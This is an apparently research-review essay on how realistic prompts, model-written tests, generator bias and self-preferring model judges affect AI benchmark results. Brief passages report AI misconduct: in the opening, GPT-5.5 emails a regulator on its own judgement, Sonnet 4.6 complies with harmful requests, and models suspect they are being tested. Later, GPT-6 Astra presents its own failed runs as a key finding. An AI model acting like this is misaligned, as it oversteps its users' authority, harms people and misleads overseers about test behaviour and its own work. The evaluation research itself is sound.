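The more realistic audits also produced different behaviour. Scores for worrying conduct rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found clear evidence of wrongdoing and had no one to turn to. The realistic versions did not include that situation. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests in the realistic audits, where the auditor had placed them inside routine work. Because the scenarios had changed, these results can't show how much of the difference came from the models' suspicion that they were being tested.

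More realistic user messages are not enough to make an audit convincing. In a 2026 experiment, researchers took models that had not been trained as assistants and used WildChat prompts paired with short descriptions to teach them to write a prompt from a description. The resulting prompts were much harder to tell from real ones than those by Claude Haiku 4.5, although quality dropped when the descriptions came from coding sessions instead of WildChat. The researchers then let Petri's auditor use one of these models in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The share of comparisons in which the first message passed as real rose from 23% to 47%, close to chance, but the audits as a whole looked no more realistic.

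The judge's reasoning helps explain why. It often identified an audit by the harmful situation or the unnatural way the conversation escalated, and better wording in individual messages did little to change either. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it also often cited a harmful situation but rarely mentioned escalation. A tester could therefore make the conversation develop more naturally, but a dangerous subject may raise suspicion even when the user is real.

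Britain's AI Security Institute describes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). One is the environment, such as an artificial set of files, which testers can improve. The other is the task itself. The institute thinks this second kind of suspicion may be unavoidable for some high-stakes tasks, because people probably don't yet give them to models in real use.

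## Does an unrepresentative test change which system wins?

Someone choosing between two chatbots mainly needs to know which is better. If unrealistic prompts lower both chatbots' scores by ten points, the better one still wins. The choice goes wrong only when the prompts help or hurt one chatbot more than the other. How often it goes wrong depends on how far apart the chatbots are in quality and how they differ.

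### A university chatbot

MiNIonek is a chatbot for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. To answer a question, it searches the faculty's web pages and PDF documents, and a language model writes an answer from the results. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested the search step with two sets of questions. They generated one set from the documents with Google's Gemini Notebook, using its default interface. For the other, they asked students in a survey what they had recently needed to know about their studies, and 89 students supplied 322 different questions.

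| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About the academic calendar | None | 7.5% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Documents needed to answer them | 165 | 53 |
| No single static source | 0% | 49% |

(The students' figure of 53 documents covers only the 165 questions that had a single source.)

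One generated question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. Students wrote questions like "Session end date?" and "Timetable?". Across all categories, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and student questions was 0.203 bits. Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits, so the smaller size of the student set doesn't explain the divergence.

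The 49% of student questions that couldn't be matched to a single document needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. A good chatbot might respond to these by asking what the student means or referring them to the office. The generated questions can't test whether a chatbot does this, because Gemini Notebook wrote each one from a document that answers it.

Kucia and Gawlik then compared three search methods on the other 165 student questions. Two compare embeddings to match by meaning, but use different databases (ChromaDB and Qdrant). The third adds a search for exact keywords. The table shows how often the right document was among the top five results.

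| Search | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, meaning only | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, meaning only | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, meaning and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The keyword search came out ahead on the generated questions but not on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik explain that a long question contains many words that might appear in the right document, while a short one gives a keyword search few words to match.

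They call this an inversion of the ranking, which is too strong. On the 165 student questions, 54.5% is 90 successes and 52.7% is 87, and chance could easily produce a difference of three. When only the first result counts, instead of the top five, the keyword version is ahead by one question. The student set is also too small to rule out a modest advantage for keywords, since the 4.7-point lead on the generated questions would amount to only about eight questions here.

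But the choice of system can change even if the ranking doesn't reverse. Someone who saw only the generated questions would have a reason to accept the slowest search. With the students' results, the three searches are so close that speed becomes the obvious way to choose, and ChromaDB is about eight times as fast as the keyword version. (More than half of the extra time comes from using Qdrant, which is slower than ChromaDB even without keywords.)

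All three searches did much worse on the students' questions, and not only because the mix of subjects was different. Success rates fell in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets share, so reweighting the generated questions by subject would not have predicted the students' results. The exception was class schedules, where students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were so elaborate that the searches did poorly on them.

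The student questions also have a weakness as a test, because about a quarter of the 165 have the same source, the academic calendar. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested documents would succeed 54.5% of the time, as often as the best of the three searches. On the generated questions it would succeed only 23.3% of the time. Both figures overstate how well such a program would do in practice, because it would have to know in advance which documents are requested most in the test. A set that matches demand closely can therefore be poor at distinguishing good searches from bad ones.

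The students' questions also came from a survey, not from logs of the chatbot in use. Kucia and Gawlik suggest that survey fatigue may have made the questions shorter than real ones, in which case the keyword search might do better in practice than it did here. The 89 students contributed more than three questions each on average, so the questions are not fully independent.

### Model-written tests that rank models well

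Other researchers have found that model-written tests can rank language models much as human-written ones do. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) used two existing datasets for each of three tasks. Six models, two each from the GPT, Llama and Mixtral families, generated their own versions of every dataset from a few real examples. The study then tested all six models on the generated versions and on 200 examples from each original dataset.

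The table shows the rank correlation between a generated test and the original. The range covers the six models that wrote the tests.

| Task | Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what a request is for | SNIPS, 7 purposes | 0.83–0.94 |
| | ATIS, 17 purposes, air travel | 0.77–0.94 |
| Rate how similar two texts are | News headlines | 0.77–1.00 |
| | Tweets | 0.77–0.94 |
| Find and label names in a text | Literature | 0.60–0.94 |
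| | Politics | 0.43–0.89 |

The generated tests worked less well for finding names, which Maheshwari and colleagues attribute to the task's complexity. A text can contain several names, and the model has to find where each one starts and ends. The figures above count only exact matches. With credit for partial matches, the correlation for politics fell as low as 0.09, and it was only 0.20 when the researchers averaged each model's scores over all six generated versions.

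A generated test can rank models well even when its scores are far from the real ones. For the ATIS data that GPT-4o wrote, the rank correlation between real and generated scores was 0.94, but their mean squared difference was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical score was therefore off by about 0.33, the square root of 0.11. Such a test could help someone choose a model but would give a poor estimate of how many customers' requests the model would misread.

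These results compare model-written tests with human-written ones, and neither kind necessarily matches what people ask chatbots. The generators were also given real examples, which probably helped keep their output close to the originals.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues came closer to testing open-ended chat in *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (2025). They gave the generator an instruction rather than examples, and the instruction had blanks for properties such as the topic, difficulty, length and the writer's background. The blanks for English can be filled in about 9.8 million ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 prompts for each test and graded the answers on a six-point scale.

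The researchers compared the resulting chat rankings of up to 22 models in four languages with the rankings from Chatbot Arena visitors' votes. They also had Claude grade answers to Arena-Hard's prompts in the same way, using machine translations for the languages other than English. The table shows the share of model pairs that each test ordered the same way as the votes, where guessing would give 50%.

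| Language | Model-written prompts | Arena-Hard prompts | Standard benchmarks, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 90% | 83% |
| Chinese | 84% | 90% | 83% |
| French | 85% | 83% | 76% |
| Korean | 85% | 92% | 79% |

In every language, the model-written prompts beat the average of the standard benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice tests. The English set cost about $5 to make, compared with $500 for Arena-Hard.

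The comparison with Arena-Hard is better evidence about the prompts, because the judge and the grading stayed the same. Prompts from real visitors matched the voters' rankings more closely in three of the four languages. In English, the rankings they produced differed from the voters' on 22 of 231 pairs of models, compared with 33 for the model-written prompts. Arena-Hard has an advantage here, since its prompts come from the site that supplied the votes. The model-written prompts did better in French, but the difference is too small to mean much. The published percentages fit a comparison of 12 models, which form 66 pairs, so the difference was one pair.

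Agreement with the English votes also varied with the model that wrote the prompts. With Claude as the judge, it ranged from 75% for prompts by Llama-3.3-70B to 85% for Claude's own. The choice of judge mattered at least as much. On Claude's prompts, agreement ranged from 70% with a small Qwen model as judge to 85% with Claude, so realistic prompts with a weak judge could still produce a poor ranking.

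More varied prompts also helped. Adding more properties to the instruction could raise agreement by over six percentage points, while increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 500 raised it by only about 2.5. Variety makes a test less likely to depend on a narrow skill that one model has.

Pombal and colleagues also tried the method on translation, with up to seven systems in each of 11 language pairs. Their ranking agreed with professional translators' judgements on 79% of system pairs. Automatic translation metrics applied to professionally prepared texts agreed on 81% to 83%.

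### One general factor can explain most of the agreement

Two sets of prompts can produce similar rankings because good models tend to be good at most things, a pattern statisticians call a general factor. More training and a better design usually improve a model's algebra, letter-writing and trip planning together, so a test of one also gives information about the others. This would explain why scores on GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, correlate at 0.78 with Chatbot Arena votes, which cover all sorts of questions. It may also contribute to the close agreement between WildChat and Petri.

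Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* depends on the same tendency. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which is a useful summary only if the benchmarks largely agree.

A simple model makes the argument exact. Suppose each model's score on a test is the sum of two parts:

score = g + u

Here g is the model's general quality, which is the same on every test, and u is how much better or worse it does on this test's particular prompts. If u varies equally on two tests, and is unrelated to g and to its value on the other test, the correlation between the tests across a group of models is

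r = σ²(g) / (σ²(g) + σ²(u))

where σ² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If g has a standard deviation of 10 points and u one of 3, the correlation is 100/109, or 0.92. Now suppose the tester compares only the leading models, whose general quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation drops to 4/13, or 0.31, although neither set of prompts has changed.

The same assumptions give the chance that the two tests pick different winners from a pair of models (if u follows a normal distribution).

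| Difference in general quality | Chance that the tests disagree |
|---|---|
| 20 points | Almost none |
| 10 points | 2% |
| 5 points | 21% |
| 2 points | 43% |
| None | 50% |

Studies that include both weak and strong models tend to report high correlations because most of their pairs are easy to rank. The check on AlpacaEval, for example, used systems with win rates from 11% to 79%. The reported correlation is weak evidence that a test can rank closely matched systems, which a buyer is most likely to be choosing between.

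A correlation can even be close to perfect when the winner is wrong. Spearman's rank correlation, which Maheshwari and colleagues used, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. If a test swaps the top two models and gets the rest right, Σd² is 2. That gives 0.94 for six models and 0.999 for 22. Random rankings of six models would reach 0.94 less than 1% of the time, so such a result is good evidence that two tests measure something in common. It doesn't show that they would choose the same model.

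More prompts reduce the part of u that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from real strengths and weaknesses. If one model is better at code and a test has too much code, a larger test with the same mix will favour that model just as much.

The general factor also helps less when the test's skew affects some systems more than others. MiNIonek's three searches used the same embedding model, but the keyword version differed in a feature that works best on long questions. The generated questions were long, so they favoured that version. A tester who knows how the systems differ can sometimes predict this kind of error before running the test.

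### Close rivals on Epoch AI's own work

The leading models are now so close that small differences between tests can change their order. In Lee's breakdown of Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points overall. A model's score can change by that much between updates. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166.

Epoch also gave these two models, along with four others, 11 tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set an employee. The average excludes one of the original tasks, making a basic chart, which Epoch dropped once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. This removed a success from Fable 5.1's average, so the tie may slightly understate how useful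 that model was to Epoch.

The index and the work tasks both put these two models close together. But according to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised both models' work on every task if a person had submitted it. Hong reported in November 2026 that the models' successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of Epoch's standard. A high place on the index therefore doesn't guarantee work that Epoch would accept.

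These results are weak evidence about prompts, because Epoch's tasks differ from ordinary benchmark questions in several other ways. Models have to gather context and use tools, and people judge the finished work. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the answer-length limit set so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model could not make that mistake on a question with an answer key, however realistic the wording.

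The set of tasks is also small. If all 11 count equally, a task that one model completes and the other fails outright changes the gap between their averages by about nine points. Epoch's staff chose the tasks from their own jobs, so the results can't show which model would do better on the requests people typically send to a chatbot.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 other work tasks, which they made with 14 specialist data companies. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newer models, came first despite being weak at software engineering, so giving that field more weight could change the winner.

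Epoch and GDPx are both meant to reflect realistic professional work, but they differ in the professions they cover, their tasks and their grading. Even if they ranked the same models differently, the requests might not be the reason. To find out, a tester would have to give the models the same tools, apply the same grading standards and change only the requests.

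## Do models score higher on tests they wrote themselves?

A model may find questions it wrote easier than its rivals do, even when every model gets the same tools and grading. A model's high score on its own test isn't enough to show this generator bias, because the test may be easy for every model, as when the model and its rivals all score 95%.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured the bias relative to other models' scores. They divide a model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test, which gives its relative performance. Then

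bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own test, where the reference models average 0.64, and 0.70 on a human-written test, where they average 0.63. Its relative performance is 0.80/0.64 = 1.25 on its own test and 0.70/0.63 = 1.11 on the human-written test, so its bias is 1.25 − 1.11 = 0.14.

### Seven models on their own tests

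Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write multiple-choice tests of mathematics and language understanding, with answer keys. Every model then took every test. For comparison, the study used two popular human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The models generally did better on their own tests, with an average bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 64%, a bias of 0.103 equals 6 to 7 percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

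The human-written tests are a flawed baseline because some models may have seen the questions during training. A model that had memorized part of MATH would do unusually well on it, which would make its performance on every other test look poor by comparison. Yuan and colleagues used a statistical check to flag models that scored higher on the human-written test than their scores on synthetic tests would predict. It flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding, though a model that is really better at human-written questions could also be flagged. The bias of the flagged models is probably understated, and the bias of the others overstated.

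These distortions cancel out in the average, however, because the seven models were also the reference models. Their relative performance therefore averages exactly 1 on any test, including the human-written one. An average bias of 0.103 means that their relative performance on their own tests averaged 1.103. Leaked questions could shift bias from one model to another, but they could not produce the average bias.

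The result also held when Yuan and colleagues varied the set-up by adding a commonsense test, drawing the generators and reference models at random from a larger pool, and trying a second, simpler way of generating questions. The average bias ranged from 0.08 to 0.14.

An earlier experiment found a much smaller advantage. Maheshwari and colleagues, whose six models wrote versions of existing datasets, also measured how each model did on its own version. They subtracted the six-model average from each score, then compared each model's result on its own data with its results on the other models' data. Models did better on their own data, relative to that average, in 22 of 36 cases. The mean advantage across all 36 was only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' instructions included real examples, which may have reduced the influence of their own habits on the data.

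Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that small models score higher on test data they generated themselves and that large models do not. Their results show this pattern only for the two Mixtral models. GPT-4o had a larger bias towards its own data than GPT-4o-mini, and both Llama models scored slightly lower on their own data. The published average for the larger Llama model, −0.095, is the sum of its six results, whose mean is about −0.016.

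### Mistakes in the answer key

A model that puts a wrong answer in a test's answer key will probably give the same wrong answer when it takes the test. It then gets credit for the mistake, and any other model that answers correctly loses the point. If 12 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong and the model that wrote the key repeats all its answers, it scores 100%, while a model that answers every question correctly scores 88%.

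Errors on this scale are realistic. Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to check the answer keys, and it marked 87.7% of the answers correct on average.

Models don't always repeat themselves, but they agree with themselves more than with one another. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and let T be the number of models. Yuan and colleagues compare the average chance that a model matches a key it wrote (E₁) with the average chance that it matches a key by a model drawn at random from the same group (E₂). The difference is

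E₁ − E₂ = (1/2T²) ΣᵢΣⱼΣ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so self-written keys raise the average score unless all the models give each answer with the same probability. For example, suppose model A answers "12" 90% of the time and "15" otherwise, while model B answers "12" 20% of the time and "15" otherwise. A matches its own key 82% of the time and B matches its own 68%, an average of 75%. If the key comes from a randomly chosen model, the average is 50.5%, and neither average depends on which answer is right.

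Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time to find out how much of the bias came from the answer key.

| Possible source of bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human-written questions with the model's own key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
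| Wording | Human-written questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Whole test | The model's questions and key | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong answers were by far the largest source in both subjects. The three parts add up to more than the whole, so either they overlap or the separate tests don't measure each one accurately. For instance, a model may make more mistakes on MATH problems than on problems it wrote. The first row would then overstate the effect of the answer key on the model's own test.

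The figures for the choice of questions are the least certain. Yuan and colleagues planned to have people reword and answer the models' questions, but this would have taken too much work, so they used o3-mini instead. Any mistakes or tendencies of o3-mini therefore affect the figures. Two of the seven models also came from OpenAI, and o3-mini's wording might have been similar to theirs.

### Tests with an independent answer key

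If most of the advantage comes from the answer key, it should shrink when something other than the question writer determines the answers. Several benchmarks published in 2026 determine answers this way and use newer models. They also record which model wrote each question, which makes it possible to check for bias, although they were not designed to replicate Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Most of these checks pool the models of one developer, so a model's "own" questions may come from another model by the same developer.

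*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested whether models understand rules about software versions. One question is whether version 1.0.5 satisfies the requirement ">1" (in some systems it doesn't, because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later). Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each wrote 60 questions, and another 60 came from official test suites. The researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and kept a question only if two independent programs agreed on the answer.

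| Model | Own family's questions | Other families' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% |

None of the advantages is statistically significant, and with only 60 questions per family, even GPT-4.1's ten-point gap could be due to chance. The only significant difference is Gemini's, which scored lower on its own questions. Chen and Liu call this "anti-favoritism", but a simpler explanation would be that Gemini's questions were the hardest for every model. That would lower Gemini's score on its "own" questions and the other five models' scores on "other" questions, which is the pattern in the table. Comparing scores on own and other questions isn't enough to separate bias from difficulty.

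The same problem affects *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), a test of wine knowledge, but its published results help to resolve it. Khudov collected facts from sources such as government registries and Wikipedia, then had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn them into multiple-choice questions. Fixed templates supplied the rest of the 3,266 questions. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 percentage points higher on questions written by Anthropic's models than on the others. Google's models scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions written by Google's models, and OpenAI's models showed no clear difference.

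Khudov compared every model family on every other family's questions. Google's questions were harder for all the models, while Anthropic's were easier only for Anthropic's own models, which looks like real generator bias. A shared mistake in the answer key is an unlikely cause because the answers came from outside sources. Khudov suggests that traces of Claude's style remained in the questions. If so, style can matter much more than Yuan and colleagues' figures imply, at least for one family on one subject.

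*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require external tools, such as databases and web services. Models from several families wrote the tasks, and a program checked whether the required actions and results had occurred. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest, and the median difference was −0.2. But GPT-5.4 mini scored 28.2 points higher on its own family's tasks, and GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks compared with 46.4% of the rest.

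Those figures may partly reflect easier tasks, but the design could also favour the model that wrote a task. Each task began as a goal that a model had already achieved, and the benchmark replays the results recorded during that run. If a tested model makes a call that doesn't match a recorded one, it gets an error, even if the call would have worked on the live service. Models that tend to approach tasks the way the original model did may get fewer of these errors.

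The outliers hardly affected the ranking. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks from its score, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the old one. Only three pairs of adjacent models swapped places, including GLM-5.1, which fell from second to third. Having several model families write the tasks limits how much any one model can gain. A test written entirely by GLM models could have moved GLM-5.1 much further.

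### Writing the test and judging the answers

When there is no answer key, a tester may use the same model to write the prompts and judge the responses. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tried to separate the two roles (their lead author is not the Xu of the Magpie paper). They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mainly on translation into English from four languages with relatively little text online: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. The experiment had three versions:

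- **Writing only:** each model writes 200 texts per language, all three models translate them, and an independent program called MetricX-QE scores the translations.
- **Judging only:** the models translate texts written by people, and each model judges all the translations.
- **Both:** each model writes the texts and judges the translations.

Because the scoring scales differ, Xu and colleagues convert scores to ranks, with 1 as the best. A model's bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative bias means that it ranks better on its own test. In the version with both roles, Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own test, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's, which gives a bias of 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.55.

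| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model filled both roles, its test ranked it first, so someone choosing a translator would have got a different answer from each test. Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests both ranked Claude last.

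All three models were more biased when they both wrote the texts and judged than when they only wrote the texts, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 were even more biased when they only judged, so the results don't show that writing the texts added to the bias for those two. This comparison is rough because the judging-only version used different texts.

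The measure also uses the other two models' ratings as the standard. If Claude were the best translator and the other two underrated it, an accurate self-assessment would count as bias. The writing-only results are less vulnerable to this problem because MetricX-QE belongs to none of the three model families. They also show the smallest effect, which suggests that when the same model writes and judges a test, the judging is more likely to be the main source of bias.

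### Repetition, avoidance and familiar phrasing

The models' limited command of Bemba and Aymara may explain part of the writing bias. When the models wrote in these languages without also supplying a translation, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's were heavily repetitive. In one text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated the same Aymara word dozens of times. When it translated the text, it replaced the repetition with a normal sentence about "various other activities".

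Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own repetitive text better than other models do, but the evidence is weak. When Gemini translated its own repetitive texts into English, it kept the repetition in 90% of those in Aymara and 81% of those in Bemba. The other two models kept it in 94% of the same Aymara texts and 87% to 95% of the Bemba texts. GPT-4.1 wrote only 23 repetitive texts, and it handled them better than the other models in Bemba but worse in Aymara. Claude wrote none, yet it had the largest bias when it both wrote and judged.

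Less obvious writing habits may matter more. Texts by the same model resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Writing bias was also smaller on the most varied texts than on the most similar ones. The models' source texts were more varied when they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, and the bias there was small, ranging from −0.15 to 0.14.

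A model writing a test may also avoid what it can't do. Xu and colleagues found that the texts models wrote were easier to translate when the models also had to supply a translation. For Bemba, the MetricX-QE error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73 on Gemini's texts, but only from 4.07 to 3.89 on Claude's. Gemini may have favoured sentences it could translate, though a drop in repetition could produce the same result.

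Avoiding weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because all three models' tests still favoured them when they wrote texts without translations. Models don't always avoid their weaknesses either. *AutoCode* (2025) found that they can write valid programming-contest problems that they cannot solve. Combining known techniques into a problem can be easier than solving it, so a model told to write hard questions may do badly on its own test.

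### Chat prompts in English and Korean

Few chatbot users write in Aymara, so Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge chat prompts in several languages, using instructions adapted from the *Zero-shot Benchmarking* study.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

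Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias is about −0.2 in both languages and almost the same in Bemba. A bias of −0.2 is equivalent to GPT-4.1 moving up one place on a fifth of the prompts. They mark none of the results in this table as statistically significant, so GPT-4.1's bias might be due to chance, though its consistency across languages makes that less likely.

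Each model both wrote and judged the tests here, so the figures don't show which role was responsible. GPT-4.1 was the most biased of the three in the translation test, where the models only judged, so its judging is a likely cause.

The prompts written by Gemini and Claude may also differ from what people ask, even though the figures for both models are near zero. One English prompt in the study is written in verse and includes the question "what unseen current shapes the City's final line".

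### Search queries

Search engine researchers have looked for the same bias. Testing a search system requires a set of queries and a record of which passages are relevant to each. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and T5, an older Google model, write queries from passages. Experts discarded most of the queries, keeping 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5. The researchers added these to 51 real queries in an annual search competition, had experts judge the results, and compared how 31 systems did on each kind of query.

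All types of system tended to score higher on the synthetic queries, so those queries were easier. But the systems' ranking changed little. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.82, which means about 91% of pairs of systems kept their order. Some of the systems used GPT or T5 models to find or rank passages, and the researchers saw "little to no bias" towards systems built on the model that wrote the queries.

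A year later, an overlapping team came to a different conclusion from the same queries. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic bias towards systems that match the model used to build the test. For the queries, the evidence is a visual reading of scatter plots. The paper's regression, which estimates several influences on the scores at once, has a term for queries written by GPT-4 but none for the combination of GPT-4 queries and GPT-based systems. It can therefore show whether GPT-4's queries raised scores in general, but not whether they raised the scores of GPT-based systems more.

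The regression showed a small bias towards GPT-based systems when GPT-4 judged relevance on one measure of search quality (0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1), and no significant bias on another. *SynDL* (2024), a larger synthetic collection, found that GPT-based systems did not rank higher under GPT-4's judgements. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias may affect absolute scores considerably and rankings less.

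The results for search are weak evidence either way, because they depend on only 18 GPT-4 queries and 13 T5 queries. The small effect would still fit Yuan and colleagues' findings, because when experts decide which passages are relevant, the model that wrote the query doesn't also write the answer key, so its mistakes can't be repeated there.

The risk seems greater when a system also has to write an answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied chatbots that search a set of documents before answering. On four datasets, it compared rankings based on questions and reference answers written by GPT-4o with rankings based on human-written questions. The rankings of search settings mostly matched, but the rankings of five language models used to write the answers often differed and were sometimes partly reversed.

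Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's style may have favoured some of the models. Several of their scores are higher for answers that resemble the reference answer, which would help a model that writes like GPT-4o. But the rankings also differed on scores that don't use a reference answer. The synthetic questions were generally more specific than the human-written ones, so the questions could explain the different rankings. The study shows that GPT-4o's test was a poor guide to which model answers best, but not that the test favoured GPT-4o.

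### Tests filtered against a model

A model's role in making a test can also lower its score. In adversarial filtering, a tester removes questions that a chosen model answers correctly, usually to make the test harder. Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 550 that both get right. If the tester keeps only the 300 questions that A got wrong, B will get 150 of them right and score 50%. A will score zero if it repeats its answers, even though both models scored 70% on the full set.

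Some benchmark makers use a milder filter to offset generator bias. *SOMA* (2026), which tests how well models understand first-person video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions and also tests it. Gemini only fills in fixed templates, and human-defined rules derive the right and wrong options from existing video annotations. Four models, including Gemini, then try to answer each question without seeing the video. *SOMA* removes the question if Gemini and at least one other model answer correctly.

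This filter removes some of the questions that Gemini could guess from the wording alone. It doesn't penalize Gemini for understanding the videos, and it removes a question only if a second model also succeeds, so questions that only Gemini can guess remain. However, a tested model that took no part in the filtering keeps more of its own lucky guesses. The filter could therefore cancel an advantage for Gemini, leave part of it or turn it into a handicap. To find out which, a tester would have to compare Gemini's standing before and after filtering with its standing on questions that Gemini neither wrote nor filtered.

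## Does the advantage extend to related models and to model judges?

A model can have an advantage on a test it did not write if a related model wrote the questions or a model from its own family grades the answers. It may share a developer or base model with the model that wrote the test, and so do well on the same kinds of question. It may also have been trained on that model's outputs and write in a similar way.

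These advantages can combine in one project. Suppose a developer uses a large model to write 50,000 training instructions with answers for a small model, write 500 test prompts, and choose between the small model's answers and a rival's. The small model has been trained on prompts like those in the test and has learned to answer in the judge's style, while the rival has had neither advantage. Real tests have come close to this. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and AlpacaEval, which includes questions written by GPT-4, later used GPT-4 as both the judge and the baseline.

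Researchers can't tell from the final score which step helped the small model, so they have to vary one step at a time. Most of them have varied the judge.

### Judges and their own answers

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether model judges can recognize their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by a person or another model, and picked either the better one or the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Each model rated its own summaries higher than either of the other two did.

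The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose in proportion. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred a summary that was falsely labelled as theirs. Recognition may therefore contribute to self-preference, but the study had no human ratings of the summaries, so it can't show how often the judges were wrong.

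Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 20 if every token had a probability of one in twenty. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity because the model chose words to which it gave a high probability.

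Wataoka and colleagues compared six openly available models with human voters on Chatbot Arena conversations. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers, which are easy for the model to predict, more strongly than people did. They did so about equally whether or not they had written the answer. If this preference is the cause of self-preference, models should also favour answers from related models, which are likely to be easy for them to predict too.

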